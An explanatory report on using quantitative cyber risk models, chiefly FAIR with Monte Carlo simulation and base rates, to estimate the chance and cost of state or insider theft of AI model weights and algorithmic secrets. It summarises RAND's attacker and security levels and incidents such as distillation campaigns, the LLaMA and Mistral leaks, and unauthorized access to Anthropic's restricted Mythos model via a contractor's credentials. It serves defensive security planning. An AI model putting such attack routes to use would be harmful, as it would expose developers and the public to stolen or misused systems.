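# Quantitative cyber risk models for estimating the theft of AI model weights and secrets

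## What is being estimated, and the concepts needed

Quantitative cyber risk models usually estimate how often attacks occur, how likely they are to succeed and how much money is lost when they do. Banks and insurers have long used them. A newer use is to estimate the chance that a company building the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, will have its secrets copied by a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or one of its own employees. Such estimates would help developers decide how much to spend on security and regulators decide how much security to require. It is unclear whether any method can produce defensible estimates, especially for thefts by states, which are rare and deliberately hidden.

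### What a thief could take

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, which are then stored in a set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they embody nearly everything that makes an advanced model expensive, namely the computing, the data and the improvements in method. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the files avoids these costs and needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its network) to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief also escapes any monitoring and restrictions the developer places on its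 own users.

Algorithmic secrets are a developer's unpublished methods and research findings. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the study of weights, calls them algorithmic insights. They include designs and data-cleaning methods used in training, techniques that improve a model after its main training run, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run or better in use. Much of the progress in AI comes from such knowledge. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

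Weights and secrets differ as targets mainly in size and location. Weights of leading models run to terabytes, and a developer can keep them on a small number of guarded servers. Most staff who use the weights never need to read the whole file, so a company can give them access through an interface that makes copying hard, and it can monitor for very large outgoing data transfers. None of these measures protects an idea. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) supposes that a thief must move 2 terabytes a month to take the weights and 1 kilobyte a month to take the most useful secrets. Dean calls this a gap of about a million times, but his figures imply about two billion. He also estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

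A secret's value does not depend on its size. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 remarked that the core idea of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or party talk. They rated human intelligence work, meaning recruitment, bribery and drawing people out in conversation, as the most serious category of threat to secrets. Six of the study's 44 attack routes were added specifically for secrets, including looking over someone's shoulder and the risk from former employees.

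The thief also gains something different from each asset. Stolen weights are a working product immediately. A stolen training method is worth little to someone without the computing, data and engineers to apply it, though such a thief could still sell it to a buyer who has them. For a developer with those resources, the method improves every later model as well as the current one. The same intruder may therefore want one asset and not the other, so an estimate for "theft from an AI company" has to specify which asset it covers. The two assets also overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

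Distillation, the other borderline case, means training one's own model on the outputs of someone else's. It requires access to the model as a user but no break-in. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA have accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The copier gets an imitation of the model without obtaining the original weights. RAND nonetheless includes mimicry in its scope and lists distillation among its 38 attack routes against weights, so a count of "weight thefts" can be large or close to zero depending on whether it includes distillation, as RAND does.

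### Grades of attacker and grades of defence

The modeller also has to specify who is attacking. RAND sorts attack operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes each by the people, time and money a comparable operation would take. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the grade of attack that a system at that level should withstand.

| Attack operation | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers | Matching defence |
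|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
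| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access; or, for the insider, access and far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
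| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

The grades mark unevenly spaced points on a continuum. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and again from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold at the other two steps. RAND puts two dissimilar attackers in OC3, a hostile senior researcher and a criminal gang, because it judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment. The budgets cover only the operation itself, not a state's earlier spending on tools and access.

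RAND's wording in the right-hand column weakens as the attacker grows stronger, from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most", and RAND gives no probability for any level. Dean defines a level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the corresponding attacker and, for weights, includes only attempts that aim to finish in under two months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five attacker grades but write a separate set of levels for secrets. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2.

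The scale has entered public debate. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that in 2026 the Financial Times placed both companies at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter, and that Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that neither fully reaches SL3. If that is right, a routine operation by a leading intelligence service would have a good chance of success. These ratings do not measure how many such operations are under way.

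### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"A 10% risk of weight theft" could mean several things. The chance of an attempt is the probability that an attacker acts against the developer in a given period. Analysts often give it as a number of attempts per year, which FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a common model of cyber losses, calls threat event frequency. The chance of success, given an attempt, depends on how the attacker compares with the defence. FAIR calls this susceptibility, and security levels describe only this chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year combines the chances of an attempt and of success. The harm from a theft is separate and depends on what the model can do, who now holds it and how soon the developer finds out.

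An invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose that ten operations a year target a developer, and that its defences stop each one with Dean's 95% probability. Each attempt then succeeds 5% of the time, and the expected number of thefts per year is

r = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

This r is a rate and not a probability (with 40 attempts it would be 2). To convert it, cut the year into n slices so short that each holds at most one theft. The chance of a theft in any slice is r/n, so the chance of a year without one is (1 − r/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−r) as n grows. The chance of at least one theft in the year is therefore

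P = 1 − exp(−r),

which for r = 0.5 comes to 39%. A defence that defeats nineteen attacks in twenty still leaves about two chances in five of losing the weights within the year. RAND attaches a warning of this kind to its own scores for the feasibility of attacks, which concern a single operation: if many operations are likely, the chance that one of them gets through is higher.

Converting a rate to a probability changes the number very little for rare events. For example, a rate of 0.02 gives a probability of 1.98%. The difference is large at high rates, and a rate of 2 gives a probability of 86%. If every theft cost $200 million, the expected yearly loss in the example would be 0.5 × $200 million = $100 million. This calculation uses the rate rather than the probability because a second theft also costs money, although a second stolen copy of the same weights may do less damage than the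 first.

The formula assumes that thefts arrive independently and at a constant rate. Real attacks don't fit either assumption well, because an intruder who gets in once may leave a way back, and a failed attempt can teach the next team what to avoid. The number of attempts is also uncertain. RAND says that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but that capacity covers all their targets worldwide, and the share aimed at AI developers is not public.

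### What kind of probability, and how to work with it

Probability has two common meanings. As a frequency, it is how often something happens over a long run of similar cases, such as the share of laptops that staff lose each year. As a degree of belief, it is how strongly a person expects an event given the evidence, and it can apply to an event that will happen once or never. The theft of one particular model by one particular state has no long run of similar cases, so any probability assigned to it is a degree of belief, even if it draws on a lot of past data.

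A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group of comparable cases. Four known thefts among 20 firms over ten years would be four in 200 firm-years, or 2% per firm per year. The group is hard to choose because an AI developer resembles a software company in its habits and, if officials are right about the stakes, a weapons laboratory in its appeal to spies.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes, so that events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Checking it takes many forecasts with known results, and there are very few for weight theft. For example, observing five developers for five years gives only 25 firm-years of data. If each developer's yearly chance of theft were 1%, the chance of seeing no theft would be 78%; if it were 4%, the chance would still be 36%. Seeing no theft would therefore favour the lower figure by only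 about two to one, even if every theft became known. Forecasters can show that they are well calibrated on other questions, but whether that skill carries over to weight theft is itself a matter of judgement.

Monte Carlo simulation handles inputs that nobody knows exactly. The analyst gives each input a range, say 2 to 20 attempts a year and a 1% to 15% chance of success. A computer then draws values at random from these ranges many thousands of times and records the spread of the results, which is only as reliable as the ranges.

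A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows and probabilities showing which depend on which. It is useful when several barriers stand between the attacker and the weights. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but nearly 10% of the time if one stolen administrator password opens both. The analyst has to state which case applies when drawing the diagram.

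### Why the problem is hard

Known cases are scarce. In 2024 RAND identified one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Two years later, Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, still found few known instances of stolen weights, but many complaints about distillation. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, had just asked five leading companies for data on every known attempt, which suggests that no usable count existed.

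The most capable attackers also try to keep their operations secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations will systematically underestimate how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are. The size of that error is unknown, and no simple factor will correct a count of public cases.

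Even the victim may not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The evidence is weaker still for secrets, because a rival that suddenly adopts an unpublished method may have stolen it, hired someone who remembered it or discovered it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat independent discovery as a normal way for a secret to lose its value.

Finally, attackers, unlike floods, respond to what defenders do. An intelligence service that finds the network well guarded can try a supplier, a cleaner or a job applicant instead. A success rate measured before a security upgrade therefore may not hold after it. A common way round this is to estimate what each attack would cost, on the reasoning that a $500,000 break-in will deter anyone with less to spend or less to gain. RAND objects that states build their tools once and use them repeatedly, so the extra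 cost of one more target is far below the price an outsider would pay.

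## A FAIR analysis of a model weight theft

FAIR turns the calculation of attempts, successes and costs into a standard procedure. Jack Jones created it after working for ten years as chief information security officer at three companies, according to UNC Charlotte's *Jack Jones*, a speaker profile. The Open Group, an industry consortium, later made FAIR a standard in two parts. *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, first published in January 2009, defines the factors, and *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, first published in October 2013, sets out the procedure. The current versions of both date from November 2021. Jones chairs a separate body, the FAIR Institute, which keeps its own version, the *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025). FAIR was the method banks used most to quantify cyber threats, according to *Modelling cyber risk*, an article Risk.net published in 2018 or earlier.

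### The tree of factors

FAIR defines risk by how often losses will probably occur and how large they will probably be. It splits both into a tree of smaller factors.

| Factor | How the analyst gets it | In a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency (CF) | Direct estimate, times per year | How often a state's operators come within reach of the developer's systems |
| Probability of action (PoA) | Direct estimate | Chance that operators within reach go on to attack |
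| Threat event frequency (TEF) | CF × PoA | Campaigns per year |
| Threat capability (TCap) and resistance strength (RS) | Percentiles on a scale of all attackers | Skill and resources of the operators; the strongest attacker the defences can stop |
| Susceptibility | Pr(TCap > RS) | Chance that a campaign ends with the weights copied |
| Loss event frequency (LEF) | TEF × susceptibility | Thefts per year |
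| Primary loss (PL) | Sum of the direct costs | Investigation, rebuilt systems |
| Secondary loss | Chance that outsiders react (SLEF) × cost of their reaction (SLM) | Rivals' gains, lost customers, lawsuits |
| Loss magnitude | PL + SLEF × SLM | Average cost of one theft |

For an average year, the whole tree reduces to one line:

mean yearly loss = CF × PoA × Pr(TCap > RS) × (PL + SLEF × SLM).

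An analyst does not have to estimate every factor. The Open Group recommends estimating at the highest level of the tree for which good data exist, so a company with years of records on stolen laptops can estimate the loss event frequency directly. It suggests moving down a level when there are no data on past losses or when the defences have changed, and both are true for model weights.

Susceptibility can come from records, as the share of attacks that succeeded, or from comparing the percentile ratings of the attacker and the defence. The comparison works badly for states. If a state's teams are spread evenly between the 98th and 100th percentiles of attackers, susceptibility is 75% for a defence rated at 98.5 and 25% for one rated at 99.5. Nobody can measure a defence finely enough to tell those two ratings apart. The Open Group concedes that security controls have no equivalent of a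 rope's pounds-per-square-inch rating. For a theft by a state, it is more honest to guess susceptibility directly.

### Existing FAIR work on AI

*A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* sets out FAIR-AIR, the FAIR Institute's guidance for AI. Jacqueline Lebo of Safe Security wrote it for firms that adopt generative AI. It has five steps: recognise the sources of risk, write scenarios, quantify them with FAIR, rank and treat them, and decide. The five sources are staff use of unapproved AI tools, building one's own model, hosting on a model, using a managed model, and active cyber attack. Its sample result, where the asset at risk is the user's data, is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million.

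Other extensions of FAIR come closer to covering weight theft but do not address it specifically. The FAIR Institute has added FAIR-CAM, which analyses controls, and FAIR-MAM, which divides losses into finer categories such as proprietary data loss. The scenario taxonomy that accompanies its *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) includes nation-states as attackers, trade secrets as assets and training data poisoning as a method, but has no entry for model weights. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) applies FAIR to hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) and to inputs designed to fool a model.

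There seems to be no published FAIR analysis of weight theft. The closest is a Tech Jack Solutions web page that quantifies the risk of a state-backed group stealing AI research. Its frequency estimate is based partly on a statistic that groups linked to China carry out 58% of state-sponsored attacks on the technology sector. That share shows who the likely attackers are, but not how many attacks a firm should expect. Tech Jack Solutions labels the estimate illustrative.

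### An invented developer

Suppose a developer keeps the weights of its best model on its own servers, and the scenario is that a foreign intelligence service steals those weights within the next year. The Open Group advises a separate analysis wherever attackers differ much in capability, method or frequency, so criminal gangs and disloyal employees would each need one. The theft of algorithmic secrets would also need its own analysis.

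The analyst also has to define what counts as one attempt, which here is a campaign, meaning a sustained operation aimed at the weights. A single malicious email is only a small part of a campaign. If the analyst counted emails to estimate frequency but judged susceptibility per campaign, multiplying the two would give a meaningless result.

| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
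| State campaigns per year | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.42 |
| Susceptibility | 2% | 10% | 40% | 13.7% |

All six guesses are illustrative. Counts of past state intrusions could give the frequency row some support, but the susceptibility row would still depend mostly on judgement.

The Open Group describes a way of forming such ranges, which it credits to the writer Douglas Hubbard. The analyst starts with an absurdly wide range and narrows it, imagining two bets at each stage with the same $1,000 prize. One pays if the true value falls in the range, and the other pays if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it. The exercise checks whether the range matches the analyst's own confidence. For everyday quantities, the analyst can later find out whether the range contained the true value. That isn't possible here,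 because nobody ever observes a developer's true susceptibility to a state campaign.

The means come from PERT, a technique that dates from 1958 and the planning of projects. It draws a smooth hump between the minimum and the maximum, with its peak at the most likely value (the mode). Mathematically the hump is a beta distribution stretched over the range, with

α = 1 + 4 × (mode − min) / (max − min) and β = 1 + 4 × (max − mode) / (max − min).

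The two always add up to 6, so the mean, min + (max − min) × α/6, simplifies to

mean = (min + 4 × mode + max) / 6.

For susceptibility this is (2 + 40 + 40) / 6 = 13.7%. FAIR does not require PERT, and the FAIR Institute lists the belief that it does as a common misperception.

### The simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the following steps thousands of times, once for each imaginary year.

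1. Draw a frequency from its curve, say 1.2 campaigns a year.
2. Draw a susceptibility, say 9%, and multiply. The rate for this year is 1.2 × 0.09 = 0.108 thefts.
3. Draw the number of thefts from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events at a steady rate. At a rate of 0.108 it gives no theft 89.8% of the time, one theft 9.7% of the time and more than one 0.5% of the time.
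4. Draw a cost for each theft, add the costs up and record the total.

Another simulated year might have 2.5 expected campaigns, each with a 30% chance of success, which gives a rate of 0.75 thefts and a 53% chance of at least one. A third might have 0.7 expected campaigns and a 4% chance of success, for about a 3% chance of theft. Out of 10,000 simulated years, about 1,700 contain at least one theft, so the yearly chance is about 17%. A second batch of 10,000 would typically change the count by about 40, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

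Multiplying the two means gives an estimate without a computer. The rate is 1.42 × 0.137 = 0.19 thefts a year, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − exp(−0.19), or about 18%. This estimate is slightly high because the chance levels off as the rate rises, so draws with high theft rates raise the average chance less than proportionally.

### Why the guessed maximum matters so much

Changing one or two guesses at a time shows how much the result depends on them.

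| Inputs | Mean susceptibility | Thefts per year | Yearly chance, from the means | Yearly chance, averaged over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13.7% | 0.19 | 18% | 17% |
| Most likely susceptibility 2% | 8.3% | 0.12 | 11% | 11% |
| Maximum susceptibility 80% | 20.3% | 0.29 | 25% | 23% |
| Most likely 2%, maximum 10% | 3.3% | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| Original limits, flat curves for both inputs | 21.0% | 0.47 | 38% | 34% |

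In the original inputs, susceptibility averages 13.7%. The most likely value (10%) and the maximum (40%) each contribute 6.7 percentage points of that, even though the formula gives the most likely value four times the weight. If an analyst lowers the most likely value to 2%, the average is still 8.3%, with 6.7 points coming from the maximum. Only a lower maximum brings the average much closer to the analyst's best guess, as the fourth row shows. Lowering the minimum to zero would take off only a third of a point.

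The analyst also has the least evidence for the maximum. Audits and staged attacks by hired testers show how the defences usually perform. The worst case depends on factors such as a software flaw known only to the attacker, and a risk manager quoted in *Modelling cyber risk* thought that banks cannot model such attacks at all. For AI developers, 40% and 80% are both arguable. If Rosen is right that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully reaches SL3, RAND's scale offers no assurance against an OC4 operation, and 80% is not absurd. Dean's definition of a well-matched defence implies 5%.

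The maximum is part of the problem, because PERT treats it as a ceiling while the Open Group's standard asks for a value that the outcome will exceed one time in twenty. An analyst who follows the standard and then enters that number into a PERT tool cuts off the worst twentieth of cases, where thefts are most likely. The standard also advises a flat curve when the analyst knows only the two limits. Using flat curves for both inputs doubles the answer, to 34%, so the lower figure depends heavily on the claim to know the most likely values.

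FAIR's assumption that its factors vary independently matters less. It is doubtful, because the Open Group itself describes attackers as weighing the target's value, the effort and the risk of getting caught. More susceptible targets should therefore attract more campaigns. The standard deviations are 0.58 campaigns for frequency and 6.6 percentage points for susceptibility, and any such link can add at most their product, 0.04, to the rate. That would raise the yearly chance of theft to at most 21%. This limit does not cover links between the developer's own controls, which the analyst's range for susceptibility has to allow for.

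Estimated risk can also be low only because attacks are rare, a condition the Open Group calls "unstable". If a state ran ten campaigns a year against this developer, the mean rate of successful thefts would rise to 1.37 a year, and the chance of at least one theft in a given year would rise to about 75%, with no change in the defences.

### Whose losses are counted

The money side of the tree has six forms of loss: lost productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, competitive advantage, and reputation. The developer still has its copy of the weights after a theft, so the cost of training them, which can be $78 million or more, counts as a replacement loss only if the theft forces the developer to train a new model.

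Lost lead is probably the largest item, and FAIR places it under competitive advantage. Suppose that being ahead of its rivals earns the developer $50 million a month and that a stolen copy lets a rival catch up six months early. The loss is then $300 million. It is usually a secondary loss, since it depends on someone using the weights to compete. If the chance of that is 60%, and the investigation and rebuilding cost $30 million, one theft costs on average

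$30 million + 0.6 × $300 million = $210 million,

and 0.19 thefts a year make a mean yearly loss of about $41 million. The median year costs nothing, because five years in six pass without a theft.

A foreign intelligence service, though, may sell nothing and keep the model for its own spying or weapons work. This is the theft that would most alarm a government, but the developer loses the least from it because it keeps its customers and its lead. Only the $30 million remains, and the mean yearly loss falls to about $6 million.

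This follows from how FAIR defines loss. The Open Group measures risk from the perspective of the primary stakeholder, the organisation that owns the asset or is accountable for it. Harm to anyone else counts only if the primary stakeholder has to pay for it. If criminals used stolen weights to attack a hospital, the hospital's losses would count only to the extent that it recovered them from the developer in court. Such losses may be far larger than the developer's own. Undetected thefts are also left out, because the Open Group classes an unnoticed break-in as a threat event that becomes a loss event only when discovered. Under a strict application of this rule, a developer that improved its monitoring would report more risk. The 17% above departs from the rule and counts every theft, detected or not.

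*Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) describes FAIR as quantifying only financial losses. This is true of the Open Group's version, which requires losses to be expressed in money, but the FAIR Institute permits other units, such as the probability that a mission fails. Whatever the unit, the analysis still measures harm to the model's owner. A regulator could keep the frequency half of the tree, which doesn't depend on the owner's finances, and replace the magnitude half with its own estimate of public harm.

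### Whether such forecasts come true

No published study seems to compare FAIR forecasts with the losses that firms later suffered. The closest evidence concerns cyber incidents in general. Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed empirical studies of cyber harm and found that cyber losses are not exceptional, in typical or extreme cases, which is mildly encouraging for fitting standard loss curves to ordinary incidents. They also found that researchers dispute whether data breaches are becoming more frequent.

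Woods and Böhme's findings on security measures bear more directly on susceptibility. In simple comparisons, firms that spend more on security have more break-ins, presumably because firms that attract attackers also buy more protection. Woods and Böhme found that when studies account for the threat and for how exposed a firm is, indicators of security help explain which firms are compromised. An analyst who estimated susceptibility from raw industry figures could therefore wrongly conclude that security spending increases it. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), which builds on FAIR, cites work that predicts incidents from what outsiders can observe about an organisation, and reports generally stronger results for individual machines. These methods learn from many incidents with known outcomes, and there are almost none for weight theft.

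Practitioners disagree about these models. Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, told Risk.net that modelling the loss from a particular cyber event was "at best, a guess". Supporters answered that FAIR helps banks decide which threats to deal with first. Kovrr, a company that builds such models, concedes in *What a Cyber Risk Number Cannot Tell You* (2026) that a model describes many possible years, of which a firm experiences only one. At a steady rate of 0.19 thefts a year, the invented developer would still have a 14% chance of going ten years without a theft, and by then the defences, the attackers and the model would all have changed.

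The Open Group accepts most of this. It acknowledges that data cannot properly support estimates of rare events under any method, but adds that the rarity is itself a kind of data. For weight theft, a low count of known cases is only weak evidence of rarity, because thefts can go unnoticed.

### Numbers against colours

The usual alternative to FAIR is a rating, either red, amber and green or a score from one to five. When critics call FAIR guesswork, its supporters reply that a rating is also a guess, but one that doesn't show what was guessed. The Open Group's *Open FAIR™ Risk Analysis Process Guide* objects that "high risk" means entirely different things to different analysts. Two people who both mark weight theft amber may have 5% and 50% in mind and never find out. If they write down 40% and 80% as their maximum susceptibility, they know what they disagree about and can run the model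 with each figure.

Multiplying scores can also mislead. Many firms multiply a likelihood score by an impact score. Lost laptops might get 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and weight theft 2 and 5, so both come to 10. But fifty lost laptops a year at $3,000 each cost $150,000, while the estimated yearly loss from weight theft at the invented developer is $41 million. The Open Group objects that such scores are only ranks, so a 5 is not five times as bad as a 1, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. Turning a calculated figure back into a label also loses information. The Open Group's sample scale labels any yearly loss above $10 million "severe". The same label therefore applies to the $41 million from the original inputs, the $25 million from the version with a most likely susceptibility of 2%, and the $61 million from the version with a maximum of 80%.

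This is a good argument for writing the guesses down, but it isn't evidence that the resulting figure is right. Readers also tend to trust a figure like 17.6% more than a colour rating. The Open Group's rule is that a result should have no more significant digits than the least precise input, so the invented developer's yearly chance of theft should be given as "about 20%".

The figure is most useful when a decision depends on it. Suppose a new control would halve susceptibility and cost $15 million a year. It would save the developer about $20 million a year with the original inputs, and $30 million if the maximum susceptibility were 80%. If the most likely susceptibility were 2%, it would save only $12 million, less than it costs. The analyst can therefore advise management to investigate the most likely susceptibility before buying the control. Including harm to outsiders would strengthen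 the case for buying it, but the developer's calculation leaves that harm out.

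## Counting past state intrusions into technology firms

The invented developer's 17% depended on guesses about the frequency of attempts and the firm's susceptibility to them. A base rate replaces both guesses with a count of how often states have broken into comparable firms, which gives FAIR's loss event frequency directly. The count covers only successful break-ins, because outsiders rarely hear about campaigns that a firm stops.

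### Ten large firms, 2010 to 2025

An analyst has to choose the firms before looking at the incidents, because a list based on famous break-ins would include only firms that had been breached. This count uses the ten American technology companies with the highest revenue in 2010, excluding telephone companies and distributors: Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Apple, Microsoft, Dell, Intel, Cisco, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Ranking by 2010 revenue avoids favouring firms that grew large later. Hewlett-Packard split in 2015, and the count treats its successors as one firm. Ten firms over sixteen years make 160 firm-years.

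A firm-year counts if the firm disclosed in that year that intruders had been inside its systems, and either the firm or a government attributed the intrusion to a state. Five well-documented cases qualify, and a search of every company filing might find others.

| Firm and year of disclosure | State | What the intruders reached | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010 (Operation Aurora) | China | Intellectual property | Copied, according to press reports |
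| Microsoft, 2020 (SolarWinds) | Russia | Internal accounts and code stores | Copied in part |
| Microsoft, 2023 (signing key) | China | Customers' email | No |
| Microsoft, 2024 (Midnight Blizzard) | Russia | Executives' email, internal systems | Reached, copying unconfirmed |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, 2024 | Russia | Staff email | No |

Google announced in January 2010 that an attack from China had taken some of its intellectual property. The New York Times later reported that this included code from the system that checks users' passwords. Google did not directly accuse the Chinese government, so a strict analyst could exclude the case from a count of state intrusions. An analyst who dates cases by the break-in could also exclude it from a count that starts in 2010, because Google detected the attack in December 2009.

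The number of technology firms counted as breached in the SolarWinds case depends on the meaning of "access". Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds's network-management program, Orion. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, but the US government estimated that the SVR exploited only about 100 companies further. Microsoft was one of them, and the intruders downloaded parts of the code for its Azure, Intune and Exchange products. Cisco and Intel found the infected software on some of their machines but reported no evidence of further damage.

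In late 2023, the SVR hackers Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account and used it to get into senior executives' email. By March 2024, Microsoft had evidence that they had used information from those emails to access some of its source code repositories. The same group had been in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's email since May 2023.

| What counts | Firm-years | Share of 160 |
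|---|---|---|
| State malware present, used or not | 7 | 4.4% |
| Intruders used their access | 5 | 3.1% |
| Intruders reached source code | 3 | 1.9% |
| Intruders copied source code | 2 | 1.3% |
| Intruders copied the most valuable asset | 0 or 1 | 0% or 0.6% |

A firm's most valuable asset is the one whose loss would harm it most, such as the full code of Google's search engine or Intel's chip designs. None of the ten firms has confirmed that a state stole such an asset. The signing key that Chinese hackers stole from Microsoft is a borderline case, because it gave access to customers' email. For an AI developer, the last row is the closest comparison for weights, and the source code rows are the closest for algorithmic secrets.

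If break-ins came independently and at a steady rate, only five cases in 160 firm-years would be compatible with any rate from about 1% to 7% a year. These five were not independent, since the SVR was behind three of them and Microsoft was the victim in three. Microsoft's own rate is 3 in 16, or 19% a year, while the rate for the other nine firms is 2 in 144, or 1.4%. It is unclear which rate suits an AI developer, because intruders often targeted Microsoft to reach other people's email, whereas a thief targeting an AI developer may want the developer's own product.

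### Which firms are comparable

Choosing firms by size leaves out the theft that most resembles a theft of weights. In October 2025 F5, which makes equipment that manages and protects network traffic, disclosed that hackers working for a state had kept long-term access to its systems and copied source code for its main product, BIG-IP, along with information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 is far too small for the list. Adding it as an eleventh firm would raise the rate of copied source code from 1.3% to 1.7%, but F5 would be included only because it was breached. A fair count would add every firm of F5's size. If there were 200 of them, F5's theft would be one in 3,200 firm-years, or 0.03%, though searching the other 199 would probably turn up more cases.

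Weapons makers are another possible comparison, and states have stolen their most valuable assets. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to break into Boeing and other contractors for data on the C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. A base rate built on such firms would put more weight on the last row of the table. It would suit an AI developer better if governments come to treat leading models as military assets rather than mainly as commercial products.

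Security companies count far more intrusions than the five above. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) summarises a report by CrowdStrike, a security software vendor. The report found that criminals who sell access to company networks advertised access to 277 technology companies, nearly 30% more than a year earlier, and that activity by China-linked groups across all sectors rose 38% in 2025. Nobody has published how many firms CrowdStrike could observe, so these figures can't be converted into rates, and the increases may partly reflect more customers. Publicly confirmed cases may be unrepresentative, since CrowdStrike attributes most state intrusions into technology firms to China, while Russia was behind three of the five above.

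### What has happened at AI developers

Records from AI developers avoid the problem of comparing AI developers with other technology firms, but they cover only a few years. They also mix several kinds of event, which an analyst has to count separately.

Weights of advanced models have leaked at least twice. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online after Meta gave them to selected researchers. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an older Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases someone with legitimate access seems to have released the files. Neither leak was a state theft, but any state could then download the models.

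Two other cases involved secrets. According to the New York Times, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. Between May 2022 and May 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software of the company's AI data centres while building ties with companies in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage, which under US law requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Counting insiders like Ding would add Google in 2024, the year of his indictment, to the five firm-years above.

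In the 2026 incident at Anthropic, unauthorized users were able to send requests to a model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy its weights. Anthropic had restricted the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members of a private Discord channel got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that they guessed the model's online address using data from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment startup. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. Anthropic could end the group's access, which would have been impossible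 if they had copied the weights.

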